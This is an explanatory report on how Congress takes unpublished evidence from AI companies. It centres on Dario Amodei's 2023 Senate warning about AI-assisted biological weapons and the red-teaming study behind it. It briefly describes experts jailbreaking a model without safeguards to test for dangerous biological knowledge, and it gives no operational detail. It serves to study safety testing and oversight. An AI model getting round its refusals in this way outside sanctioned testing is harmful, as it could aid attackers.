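# AI companies' unpublished findings in testimony to Congress

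## How does Congress take evidence from an AI company?

Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) companies have told the United States Congress about dangers they found in their own research, usage logs and model tests. Legislators often could not read the evidence behind these statements. In the central case, in July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could supply the knowledge still missing for large-scale biological attacks. Later statements by AI companies and their staff concerned cyberattacks, copied models and failures of safety practice.

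Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An unpublished finding is a result that someone states to Congress although its data, method or full report is not public. A finding is checkable if its source has stated and documented it well enough that someone outside the company could show it was wrong. Whether a finding is checkable depends partly on the company and partly on Congress, whose rules require fairly little of witnesses.

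### Terms the labs use

Amodei defined red teaming for the senators as adversarial testing that uncovers bad behaviour in an AI system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record of the July 2023 hearing. Experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model so that its developer can find the weaknesses. This shows what a determined expert can get from the model, but not whether the output would help anyone do harm. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with other sources such as the internet. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not, so a company can red-team a model for months and still have no figure for uplift.

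A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The company writes the policy, and usually it also runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### From invitation to printed record

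Witnesses testify before a Senate committee only by invitation. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, committee staff identify possible witnesses and often interview them. The chair then usually sends a formal letter of invitation with the purpose and date of the hearing and any limit on speaking time.

The witness next files a written statement, normally at least one day before appearing if the hearing is in the Senate. Committees seldom limit its length, according to the Congressional Research Service's companion guide on testimony, also titled *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). At the hearing, the witness delivers a short version. Staff read the full statement beforehand and often draft the questions that senators ask.

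Amodei testified on July 25, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, presided, and the record lists five senators as present. After the opening statements, Blumenthal asked the three witnesses to stand and take an oath, "in accordance with the custom of our Committee". Most Senate committees rarely swear in witnesses at hearings on legislation, and use the oath mainly for investigations and confirmations.

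The three witnesses spoke in turn, and senators then questioned them in seven-minute rounds. The questions covered elections, Google's stake in Anthropic, compensation for personal data and the open release of models. Blumenthal adjourned the hearing at 5:22, after two and a quarter hours. With three witnesses and so many subjects, senators had little time to examine any single claim.

After a hearing, senators can send a witness written questions, called questions for the record, which the committee normally prints with the answers. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks for this purpose. Senate rules also require the committee to post a transcript or recording online within 21 business days. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the public web page for the hearing, links to each witness's statement. The Government Publishing Office printed the full volume in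 2024. The volume's table of contents lists the three prepared statements and a newspaper article that Senator Josh Hawley submitted. It lists no written answers, and a reader cannot tell from it whether any senator sent questions.

House procedure is similar, and the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out the differences. The chair ordinarily gives a week's notice, two members are enough to take testimony, and each member may question each witness for five minutes. A committee may give chosen members up to an hour, or let its staff ask the questions, which suits a technical subject better.

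### Four kinds of claim

One witness may make statements that need different kinds of evidence. A test result describes what a model did, or what people did with its help, under conditions the company chose. To check it, an outsider needs to know the tasks, the testers' qualifications, the scoring method and what the company compared the model with.

A forecast extends such a result into the future. In his July 2023 testimony, Amodei presented a finding about existing models and then extrapolated to later ones. Readers can eventually check a forecast if the witness gave a date and described the outcome precisely enough to recognise. The test result and the forecast need to be judged separately, because either can be wrong even if the other is right.

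Other testimony concerns an event that a company saw in its own logs. In December 2025 Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified to the House about an espionage campaign. Anthropic said that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the campaign and that the company had detected and disrupted it. Others have no experiment to repeat in such a case, because the event happened once. The best evidence is on the company's servers, though the victims or governments may have some traces.

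Finally, a current or former employee can describe what happened inside the company. Such an insider can contradict the employer's version, which the company's own witness is unlikely to do. But until documents or colleagues support the account, it rests on one person's memory and what that person could see.

### What a hearing lacks

A congressional hearing has no equivalent of the checks that a trial or a scientific journal applies to evidence. In a trial, the opposing side can demand documents, cross-examine an expert and call its own, and the judge can exclude expert opinion that lacks a reliable basis. A journal sends a paper to reviewers, who can insist on a description of the method. Under House rules, the committee alone judges whether testimony and evidence are pertinent, a much easier standard to meet than reliability. The Congressional Research Service does not include deciding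 whether an experiment was sound among the purposes of Senate questioning, which it lists as clarifying and expanding on testimony, building a public record and gathering information for future action.

A witness also does not have to attach any data, although committees seldom limit the length of written statements and may print charts and research materials in the record. Amodei's prepared statement takes up no more than six pages of the 2024 volume.

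Committees generally try to hear a range of views, though they are free to invite witnesses who all hold the same one. Amodei testified alongside two professors of computer science, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who had come to argue for regulation of AI, not to dispute Anthropic's claims about biology. Each chamber has a rule that lets the minority party call its own witnesses, but neither party has much reason to look for a sceptic when both find a warning persuasive. Blumenthal closed the hearing by praising its "bipartisan unanimity" on the need for federal guidance.

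### The penalties for lying

Two federal crimes cover false testimony, and the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains the elements of each. Perjury, under section 1621 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires an oath. The prosecutor must prove that the witness willfully made a material statement that the witness did not believe to be true. A statement is material if it could influence the body that hears it, even if nobody there took notice of it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

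Two doctrines limit perjury prosecutions. In *Bronston v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it deceives. Under the old "two-witness rule," one witness's word is not enough to prove that testimony was false, so the prosecutor also needs a second independent witness or trustworthy corroborating circumstances.

The false statements statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, applies even when the speaker is not under oath. It makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The penalty is up to five years in prison in most cases, and an organisation can be fined up to $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offence. The statute also covers concealing a material fact, but only if the speaker had a legal duty to reveal it. Courts have convicted corporations under this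 statute, but rarely, if ever, of perjury.

In Congress, however, subsection (c) limits the statute to administrative matters, such as claims for payment, and to "any investigation or review" under the authority of a committee or another congressional body. It is unclear whether an ordinary hearing on how to regulate AI counts as a review. The Congressional Research Service's summary includes congressional hearings among the places where the statute applies, but its detailed account confines the statute to investigations and reviews.

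The legislative history does not settle the matter either. The House Judiciary Committee's report *Government Accountability Act of 1996* (1996) discusses a bill to restore the statute after a Supreme Court ruling cast doubt on its use in Congress. The committee wanted to exempt unsworn testimony outside a "duly authorized investigation" because it feared that the threat of prosecution would discourage people from giving Congress information. It knew of no case in which prosecutors had used section 1001 against opinions in unsworn testimony. But Congress widened the bill's phrase by adding the word "review" before enacting it.

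Amodei was under oath, so the perjury statute covered every answer he gave. The larger obstacle to prosecuting testimony about an unpublished finding is its wording. If a witness swears that a model can supply "some" of the steps in a dangerous process, the prosecutor would have to show that it supplied none, or that the witness thought so, and would need the company's own records to do it. A forecast is even harder to prosecute, because perjury depends on what the witness believed when he testified, and a prediction that fails two years later doesn't prove that he disbelieved it at the time. A witness can also leave out the weak points of a study without committing perjury, as long as what he says is literally true. These laws deter witnesses from inventing findings, but they give Congress almost no protection against weak evidence that a witness sincerely believes.

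### The disclosure form

The House's "Truth in Testimony" rule also requires a written disclosure from witnesses who do not represent a government. The rule is meant to help members evaluate a witness's views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). Witnesses submit a curriculum vitae and disclose any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government payments that they or their organisation received in the previous 36 months, if these relate to the subject of the hearing. They also state whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of an organisation with an interest in that subject. The House publishes the disclosure no later than a day after the witness appears.

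Graham completed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* for a hearing of two Homeland Security subcommittees on December 17, 2025. He listed Anthropic as the organisation he represented and wrote "N/A" under fiduciary posts. He reported that Anthropic had received no federal grants or contracts and no foreign government payments related to his subject, which he described as AI-enabled cyber threats and the espionage campaign. He also listed two unpaid arrangements under which government bodies test Anthropic's models before release: a voluntary memorandum with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and a voluntary agreement with the UK AI Security Institute.

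This form might expose a conflict of interest at a think tank that depends on government grants, but it has no field for a frontier lab's main interests, which are its investors, its customers and the laws it wants Congress to pass. It also doesn't cover government contracts on other subjects. Graham did not have to say which logs Anthropic had examined, how it had identified the attackers, or whether anyone outside the company had seen the evidence.

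### How Congress can see more

A legislator can learn more most easily through a private briefing, where the company says more than it does in public and no public record is left. Blumenthal mentioned in the July 2023 hearing that he and Amodei had talked about how Anthropic tested its model for biological dangers. Such a conversation may well convince a senator, but the senator hears only the company's side, and nobody else gets any evidence to check.

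A closed session is more formal. A House committee can close a hearing by a recorded vote, with a majority of members present, if open testimony would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information or violate a law or House rule. The national security ground easily covers biological details that might help an attacker. The list does not name commercial secrecy. Senate committees must keep a transcript or recording even of a closed meeting, unless a majority votes otherwise, so members can later check what a witness told them.

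Legislators can also ask for the underlying documents by letter, as they did with AI companies in 2026. A company may decline such a request, but it cannot lawfully ignore a valid subpoena, which is an order to appear or to hand over papers. Senate standing committees and their subcommittees can issue subpoenas. Some committees let the chair and the senior minority member authorise one together, while others require a majority vote. Subpoenas are most common in investigations, and a witness who comes willingly to a hearing on future legislation would not normally face one.

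Congress needs people who can judge the documents it receives, and it has less help with this than it once had. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress founded in 1972, gave committees a technical staff to study science and technology, but it closed after Congress stopped its funding in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, now also writes technology assessments. The Congressional Research Service supplies legal and policy analysis on request. At a hearing in June 2026, Bryan Steil, chairman of the Committee on House Administration, noted that the law guarantees the service complete independence in its research, according to the committee's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*.

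That independence is valuable, but it does not give an analyst access to a company's unpublished experiment. The two bodies on Graham's form do have agreements to test Anthropic's models before release, but one belongs to the executive branch and the other to a foreign government.

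## What did Anthropic tell the Senate about biological weapons in 2023?

Dario Amodei warned the Senate subcommittee about biological weapons twice on July 25, 2023, in a written statement that its chairman had read before the hearing and in a shorter opening speech. He reported the same finding in both, but differed on what the forecast depends on. The next day, Anthropic published a blog post about the study behind the warning.

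### The written claim

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. Some, such as bias and misinformation, were already present, while the possible loss of control over autonomous systems was further off. He most wanted the senators to look at the risks in between, two to three years away, and was "especially" concerned about biology.

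Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with outside biosecurity experts on whether current AI systems could fill in some of the harder steps in producing a biological weapon. He wrote that, without AI, certain steps require specialised expertise and knowledge that an attacker cannot find "on Google or in textbooks". This premise is important because a chatbot that repeats what a search engine already offers adds little danger.

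He then reported that current systems could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably", and called this the first signs of risk. The result is modest. It is also vague, because he did not say how many steps there were or how often the systems got them right.

Amodei then said that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems Anthropic expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, unless suitable guardrails were in place. He did not give a probability for that risk.

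Amodei also said that Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". He named none of them and did not say what data they had seen. Their reaction is some evidence for the findings if they knew the field, but Anthropic chose whom to brief and what to show them, and they could have found the results disquieting without checking them. Amodei added that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had raised similar concerns in Senate testimony that March. Matheny's testimony gave the warning some outside support, but it was not a second study.

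Amodei wrote that he would describe the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a more detailed private briefing.

### What changed when he spoke

The printed record of the Senate Judiciary Committee shows that Amodei's speech followed the written text closely, with several changes of wording.

| Point | Written statement | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| What current models show | "nascent signs of risk" | "nascent signs of danger" |
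| Condition on the forecast | Holds if nobody puts "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" in place | None |
| Consequence | More actors could have "the technical capability" for a large-scale attack | "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" |
| Who found the results disquieting | US officials and private research institutes | US officials |
| Limits on disclosure | "very coarse" detail, with a private briefing on offer | No mention |

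The most important difference is that only the written forecast was conditional on a lack of effective safeguards. If a model had all the relevant knowledge by 2026, but its developer's safeguards reliably kept that knowledge from users, the written forecast would not be disproved. The spoken forecast would look wrong, because Amodei had told the senators that AI would enable many more people to carry out attacks, and it would not have done so.

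The condition also makes the written forecast harder to test. To find out what a model could do without its safeguards, an outsider needs a version without them, and only the developer of a closed model can provide one.

Amodei's spoken forecast left out the condition in his written statement, but a listener could have worked it out from what he said next. He went straight on to say that Anthropic had built mitigations into its own models and that "private action is not enough", and he spent the rest of his speech on laws that might reduce the danger. He was condensing the written statement into what he called "short remarks", and nothing in the record suggests that he meant to withdraw the condition.

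The stated consequence also changed, though this is easier to miss. A person with the technical capability for an attack still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid the police. The study concerned knowledge, so the written wording is closer to what Anthropic examined.

News coverage drew on Amodei's speech. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* quoted the spoken line about Google and textbooks, and reported him as saying AI could help "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors" develop biological weapons. Amodei had spoken of "many more actors" but had not said they would be unskilled.

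### When the danger was due

Amodei's account of the timing also shifted during the hearing. When Senator Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, Amodei described the biological risks in his testimony as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". This is stronger than "a substantial risk", because most people take "likely" to mean more than an even chance, while a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe could reasonably be called substantial.

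Near the end of the hearing, Senator Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do right away. Amodei called for tests and audits of new models and said this had to happen fast. For the biological risks, he said he would "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". His earlier estimate of two to three years meant July 2025 to July 2026. His new answer covered all of 2025 and 2026 and allowed some chance of the danger arriving in 2024, which began about five months after the hearing.

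Amodei repeated the condition in the same answer, warning of "a really bad time" if nothing was in place by then to restrain what people could do with AI systems. It is not quite clear whether the "target" years were when he expected dangerous models or the deadline for having rules ready. He probably meant both, since the rules would have to be ready when the models were. The two-to-three-year window is the better one to hold him to, because he used it in both prepared versions and repeated it several times under questioning.

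### How Anthropic ran the study

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the blog post of July 26, gives more detail on the method. Anthropic presented the biology work as a test project for a kind of red teaming that it hoped to repeat in other fields. In the general approach, the company and the experts first define which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate and frequent it would have to be. Anthropic pointed out that harm often requires many accurate pieces of information together, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of danger.

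Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with the experts, who learned to converse with the model, "jailbreak" it (get round its refusals) and assess its answers. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protected the public version. The results therefore show what skilled people could get from a less protected model, and an ordinary customer would presumably have got less. This is a sensible way to test for underlying ability, and it fits the condition in the written forecast much better than it fits the speech.

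Amodei had called the study "intensive". One person working full time would complete 150 hours in about four weeks, and spread over six months, it is less than six hours a week. Anthropic did not say how many experts shared the time. 150 hours is enough to find out that a model can produce worrying answers, but measuring how often it does so, across many subjects and several models, would normally require automated tests as well. Anthropic reported that it had developed "quantitative evaluations" but gave no results from them.

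The post describes the findings in general terms. Models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level. They did so often in some of the areas studied, but not in most. Anthropic found "indications" that larger models were more capable, and thought that access to tools could increase models' abilities in biology.

Anthropic also believed that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It considered both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". This was the closest Anthropic came to estimating uplift, which a legislator would most want to know, and Amodei had not given it to the senators in either version of his testimony.

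The claim that models were beginning to supply what Google could not was a judgement, and at the time of the hearing the company had no published comparison to support it. Anthropic listed a comparison between models and a search engine among its plans for future research, which it called "a very important experiment". The experts may well have known from experience which information was hard to find. That would support the claim, but it would not show how much faster or further a person gets with the model.

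Anthropic also told the Senate that changes to training had "meaningfully" reduced harmful outputs by helping the model distinguish harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. It said filters made it harder for an attacker to collect the long series of expert answers they would need. Anthropic had put these safeguards into its public model, but it published no figures comparing results before and after.

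When Blumenthal asked at the hearing about testers' qualifications, Amodei answered that the key in biology had been to have world experts and "to zero in on a few things". This was a reasonable choice given the limited hours. But it leaves open how well those few things represented the whole path to a weapon, and Amodei's forecast covered "all the missing pieces". He also warned that researchers can trust a test and later find that it was misleading.

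An outsider who had the testimony and the post would still lack most of what is needed to check the finding:

- the tasks, including how many steps the experts examined and which of them the models could supply
- the scores, or even a range for how often answers were accurate
- a comparison group of people who worked without the model
- the graders, and whether they judged answers without knowing which model had produced them
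- the names and sizes of the models that Anthropic compared
- the trend that Anthropic fitted to the results, if it fitted one, with its margin of error

Anthropic called the details of its findings "highly sensitive", which is an obvious reason to withhold the tasks but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of graders.

### Who the experts were

Neither Amodei nor the blog post named the outside experts. In a separate account of its safety practices, Anthropic wrote only that it had contracted "a third party" to evaluate its model for misuse that might affect national security. Semafor's *AI assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity and research company, for the 150 hours. Anthropic declined to comment to Semafor on the findings.

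Casagrande (2023) confirmed Gryphon's part in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, telling a Senate forum on AI that December that Anthropic had originally approached the firm to red-team its models. Casagrande is a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). He wrote that his staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. Gryphon had worked with AI developers since February 2023, which fits a six-month study that ended in July. These credentials give some support to Amodei's description of the experts as "world-class", though it remains unclear whether anyone outside Gryphon also took part.

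Kevin Esvelt, a biologist, may also have taken part in the 2023 study. MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that he has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not say when, so it does not show that he worked on the study. Esvelt also helped prepare a demonstration of the danger for a White House meeting in 2023, but he used OpenAI's ChatGPT, so the demonstration is not evidence about Anthropic's model, Claude.

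Casagrande gave the forum more detail about the testing than Anthropic had published. His team wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge and asked each one at least ten times, because a language model's answers to the same question can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

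This is consistent with "incompletely and unreliably" and more precise. But when testers ask ten or more times, a model that is right only once in ten attempts still counts as right "at least sometimes", and a user who needed to ask probably couldn't tell that answer from the nine wrong ones. Casagrande also referred to models from several developers, so his results may not all describe Claude.

### From the finding to a date

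Amodei explained the reasoning behind his extrapolation earlier in the written statement. He argued that the power of an AI system can be "measured roughly" by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

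Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives growth of about 5.7 times a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 20 times. After two years, systems would be between 32 and 400 times as powerful by this measure, and after three years between about 180 and 8,000 times. Amodei's figures therefore allow a more than forty-fold difference in power at the far end of his window. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, multiplied the same kinds of growth in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) but warned that progress in algorithms is harder to measure.

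These rates do not give a date for any particular ability without one more number, which is how much more powerful a system must be before it has that ability. If the required increase is M and power grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is:

t = ln(M) / ln(g)

At Amodei's rates, models would take 1.5 to 2.7 years to become 100 times as powerful, 2.3 to 4 years to become 1,000 times as powerful, and 3.1 to 5.3 years to become 10,000 times as powerful. Whether two to three years is a reasonable forecast therefore depends on how much more powerful a model must be to supply all the missing steps. Anthropic published no figure for the required increase and no method for estimating one.

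General research on AI progress cannot supply it either. Kaplan told the same December forum that several of Anthropic's founders had developed "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that AI systems become smarter in a predictable way as developers make them larger and train them on more data. For language models, these laws describe how the average error in predicting text falls as training grows. Even when that average falls smoothly, a particular skill may stay near zero through several generations of models and then appear quickly, or it may improve early and level off before it becomes reliable. Kaplan also mentioned Anthropic's research on "predictability and surprise" in large language models.

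Tasks with many steps make the timing still harder to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that a task needs ten pieces of information. If a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 11 percent of the time. That figure rises to 60 percent at 95 percent accuracy per piece, and to 90 percent at 99 percent accuracy. In real tasks, a person may be able to catch some errors, and mistakes tend to cluster. But a model can still look harmless on such a task for years and then improve quickly, so Amodei was right not to take much comfort from unreliable models. When they would become reliable depends on the number of pieces and the accuracy on each, and Anthropic disclosed neither.

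About three months after the hearing, Amodei acknowledged at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that although the general trend of improvement was predictable, it was "very difficult to predict" when AI would acquire specific skills, such as the ability to construct biological weapons (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). A footnote to this example cited the July blog post. He now expected such threats to become very serious "at some unknown point in the near future".

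The two statements can both be true, because a forecaster can believe there is a substantial risk of an event within three years without knowing its date. But if the arrival of this skill is very difficult to predict, the extrapolation Amodei had described to the senators was not straightforward. In a later essay on his website, he again described scaling laws as predicting growth in "general cognitive capabilities", which is a claim about overall ability and gives no timetable for any one skill.

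The two-to-three-year window may also have been a planning horizon that Anthropic judged plausible for biology, rather than a finding from the biology results. Elsewhere in the written statement, Amodei advised Congress to make policy for the technology of two to three years ahead, and he defined medium-term risks as those that would arrive in that time. He likewise based his forecast on what the systems Anthropic expected in two to three years might do. In the blog post, Anthropic wrote that the risks might become real in two to three years "rather than five or more", which sounds like a rough choice between sooner and later. A planning horizon is a respectable basis for a warning, but it is different from a trend line that crosses a threshold in 2025 or 2026.

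The best evidence for the forecast comes from an experiment that Amodei did not describe to the Senate. Casagrande reported in December that his team, with the developers' help, had tested versions of the models that simulated what had existed several months or a year earlier. They asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the earlier versions were significantly less able to answer. This is much better evidence for a forecast than growth in chips because it shows a trend in the relevant skill itself. Casagrande concluded that the same study would probably have found the risk to be low a year earlier. He also concluded that models able to give real help might already exist a year later, which made him more worried about 2024 than Amodei had been.

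However, Casagrande published no scores from this experiment, and a comparison with one or two earlier points can show a trend's direction but not whether it will continue. He also didn't say whether the models included Claude or whether his team had finished the test before July. If it had finished by then, Amodei had measurements to support his extrapolation and left them out of his public testimony.

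The trend concerned the accuracy of answers, but Amodei's forecast extended to what people could do with them. Casagrande wrote that the red teaming alone could not establish whether the knowledge was "enabling by itself", or whether a language model supplied it better than a search engine or a library. He told the senators that no sufficiently large comparison had yet measured how much the models would help an attacker, and he called this "a major shortcoming of our work so far".

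## How did senators weigh the claim, and what did they do with it?

The senators accepted Amodei's warning and hardly examined it. The record lists five senators as present on July 25, 2023. Four spoke, and only the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, raised the biological danger. No senator at the hearing asked to see Anthropic's study, or asked how often the models had answered correctly or who the outside experts were. The warning still appeared in later testimony, and the White House and several senators proposed measures against the same danger, though it is much harder to show that Amodei's testimony caused any of them.

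### The chairman's questions

Blumenthal had read the three written statements beforehand. In his opening remarks, he told the witnesses that people in Connecticut kept calling AI "scary" and that the statements reinforced those fears. He praised the witnesses for giving "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers. His praise covered all three statements, which discussed risks as large as human extinction, so it was not a verdict on the biology study in particular. He gave it before any witness had spoken, and he did not go on to ask what the facts were.

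Blumenthal then repeated the forecast more strongly. According to the printed record of the Senate Judiciary Committee, he said that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away. He thought the wait might be even shorter, because chips were becoming faster and more numerous and algorithms more effective. Amodei had written of a substantial risk in two to three years, but his extrapolation already assumed this growth in chips and algorithms, so Blumenthal was counting the same evidence twice. In the opening speeches that followed, only Amodei gave a date for biological risks.

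Blumenthal spent his first round of questions on the 2024 election. In his second, he came back to biology and described a "superhuman AI" that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own", or decide by itself to contaminate Washington's water supply. He told the witnesses that they had described such things in their testimony. Anthropic, however, had studied how much a chatbot could tell a person who wanted to do harm. A model might do that very well without being able to plan or carry out anything by itself.

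He asked whether countermeasures were within reach. Amodei replied that the critical thing was to be able to measure the risk, and that without measurement any regulation would be "a rubber stamp". Blumenthal then called on Bengio without asking what Anthropic had measured so far.

Later Blumenthal compared AI with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of accidents and failures. He said AI companies had no duty to report, so a company could make an alarming discovery and leave it "entirely undisclosed". He asked whether the witnesses would favour a reporting requirement, and they nodded. Amodei added that Anthropic's work on biology had led it to pilot a disclosure process, which was "less about reporting to the public" and more about making other AI companies aware. Blumenthal did not ask whether his subcommittee could also receive those disclosures.

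Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the only question about how Anthropic had done its study. He recalled Amodei telling him about testing Claude 2 for biological dangers with expert help over many months. He thought Amodei had also mentioned another company that "basically used graduate students" for the same task. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei declined to criticise other companies. He agreed that testers need a very high level of expertise, but thought it mattered more to have a process that people could adjust as they learned which tests worked.

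This was a good question because the testers' skill affects how much a red-teaming result is worth. But Blumenthal asked it about future legislation and treated Anthropic's study as the model, although nobody had published enough about the study to justify this. He then said that in red teaming "the details are tremendously important", but moved on to open-source models without asking for any details of Anthropic's study.

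### What the other senators asked

Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, was the most suspicious questioner, but his concerns were money and power. He asked how large a stake Google held in Anthropic. Amodei did not remember exactly and guessed "low double digits". Hawley then cited press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei said these sounded broadly correct. When Hawley asked whether Google planned to combine Claude with its search engine, Amodei said that was not happening at the time. Hawley replied that he knew that and was asking about plans.

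That exchange shows how a senator can test a witness in a few minutes, by citing a figure from another source and asking again when the first answer is incomplete. No senator did this with the biology study, though one could have asked Amodei for figures. It would have been harder, because journalists had reported on Google's investment but nobody outside Anthropic had published figures on the study.

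In his second round of questions, Hawley asked about the chip supply and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. Amodei used his forecast to argue for moving chip production to the United States faster. He said new plants might take five to seven years, while "some of these very scary applications" of AI were two to three years away. Hawley answered "Yes. Good." and turned to a newspaper report on workers in Kenya who had been paid an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent and sexual material for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

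In his closing recommendations, Amodei named 2025 and 2026 as the years to focus on for biological risks. Hawley did not follow up on this either. He thanked the witnesses and asked whether AI companies should have to pay people for using their personal data.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about faked election material, scams that imitate a relative's voice, and researchers' access to data. On data access, she had in mind social media and a bill that would make platforms share data with outside researchers. Russell told her that he had negotiated with one large platform for three years before it backed out. Bengio argued that academic researchers make good judges because many have no commercial ties and all have a reputation to protect. Amodei added that transparency was important "even as a broader issue" and began to describe Anthropic's research on what happens inside AI systems,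 but Klobuchar's time had run out. The case for letting researchers see a platform's data applies equally to a lab's tests of its own models, but nobody at the hearing made that connection.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, spoke about children's safety on social media, consumer privacy and musicians' fears that AI will copy their voices and songs. She put all her questions to Russell. Her only remark to Amodei was that he had seemed "a little aggravated" by Hawley's questions. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, does not speak in the transcript.

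These were all reasonable subjects for a panel on privacy, technology and the law, and the senators were already writing legislation on most of them. Blumenthal and Hawley had a bill to let people sue AI companies, Klobuchar had bills on AI in elections, and Blackburn and Blumenthal hoped to get their Kids Online Safety Act out of committee that week. None of the four mentioned a bill on AI and biology, so none urgently needed to know how strong the evidence was.

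The seven-minute limit on each round only partly explains the senators' silence. Shortly before the end, Hawley told the chairman that he had no more questions. Amodei had also given the senators openings by bringing up biological risks in five of his answers, including answers about incident reports and open-source models.

Reuters reported that senators of both parties had expressed alarm, "focusing on the possibility" of a biological attack. In the transcript, however, Amodei focuses on that possibility and Blumenthal takes it up, but no other senator mentions it.

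The two leading senators also made little of the claim afterwards. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, covered elections, rogue AI, foreign competitors, incident reports and open-source models, but not Anthropic's study. It quoted the part of Amodei's answer about countermeasures that dealt with risks from autonomous models, and left out the part about "the bio risks from models." *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, summarized his questions as covering Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs.

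### The other witnesses

Bengio and Russell did not dispute Anthropic's claim, and each made an argument that assumed a danger of this kind. Bengio warned that as openly released systems improve, bad actors will no longer need strong expertise in bioweapons or cybersecurity. Russell wanted the law to force companies to withdraw any system that breaks certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. Neither offered his own evidence at the hearing that current models could give such help.

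Bengio and Russell were both willing to disagree at the hearing on subjects they knew, so their agreement was not mere politeness. When Blumenthal said that everyone agreed superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, Bengio answered that it could take a few years or a couple of decades, because research is "impossible to predict". Russell, who had been in China a month earlier, thought that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from Chinese AI. But both men are computer scientists, and nothing in the transcript suggests that either had seen Anthropic's biology results, so their agreement is little evidence about the study. A biologist or a former weapons inspector could have questioned Amodei's premise about what attackers can't find in textbooks, but the subcommittee had not invited one.

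### No written questions in the record

Senators could still have followed up in writing, and Blumenthal said he might submit questions. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed volume lists no written answers and has little room for any, because the prepared statements run up to page 80 and Hawley's newspaper article begins on page 81 of 88. The committee's web page for the hearing has none either.

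The same subcommittee's next hearing on AI, held seven weeks later on September 12, 2023, makes this gap more significant. The witnesses were William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists "Responses to written questions" from all three. Dally's begin on page 54 and can fill only a page, because Hartzog's statement begins on page 55. Hartzog's responses begin on page 70 and could take up as many as 35 pages.

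The subcommittee sent written questions to AI witnesses that year, and the committee printed the answers it received. Probably nobody sent Amodei written questions for the July hearing. He may also have received some and never replied, or his answers may not have been printed, and the published volume can't rule out either possibility. The hearing record contains no written answer from him about the study.

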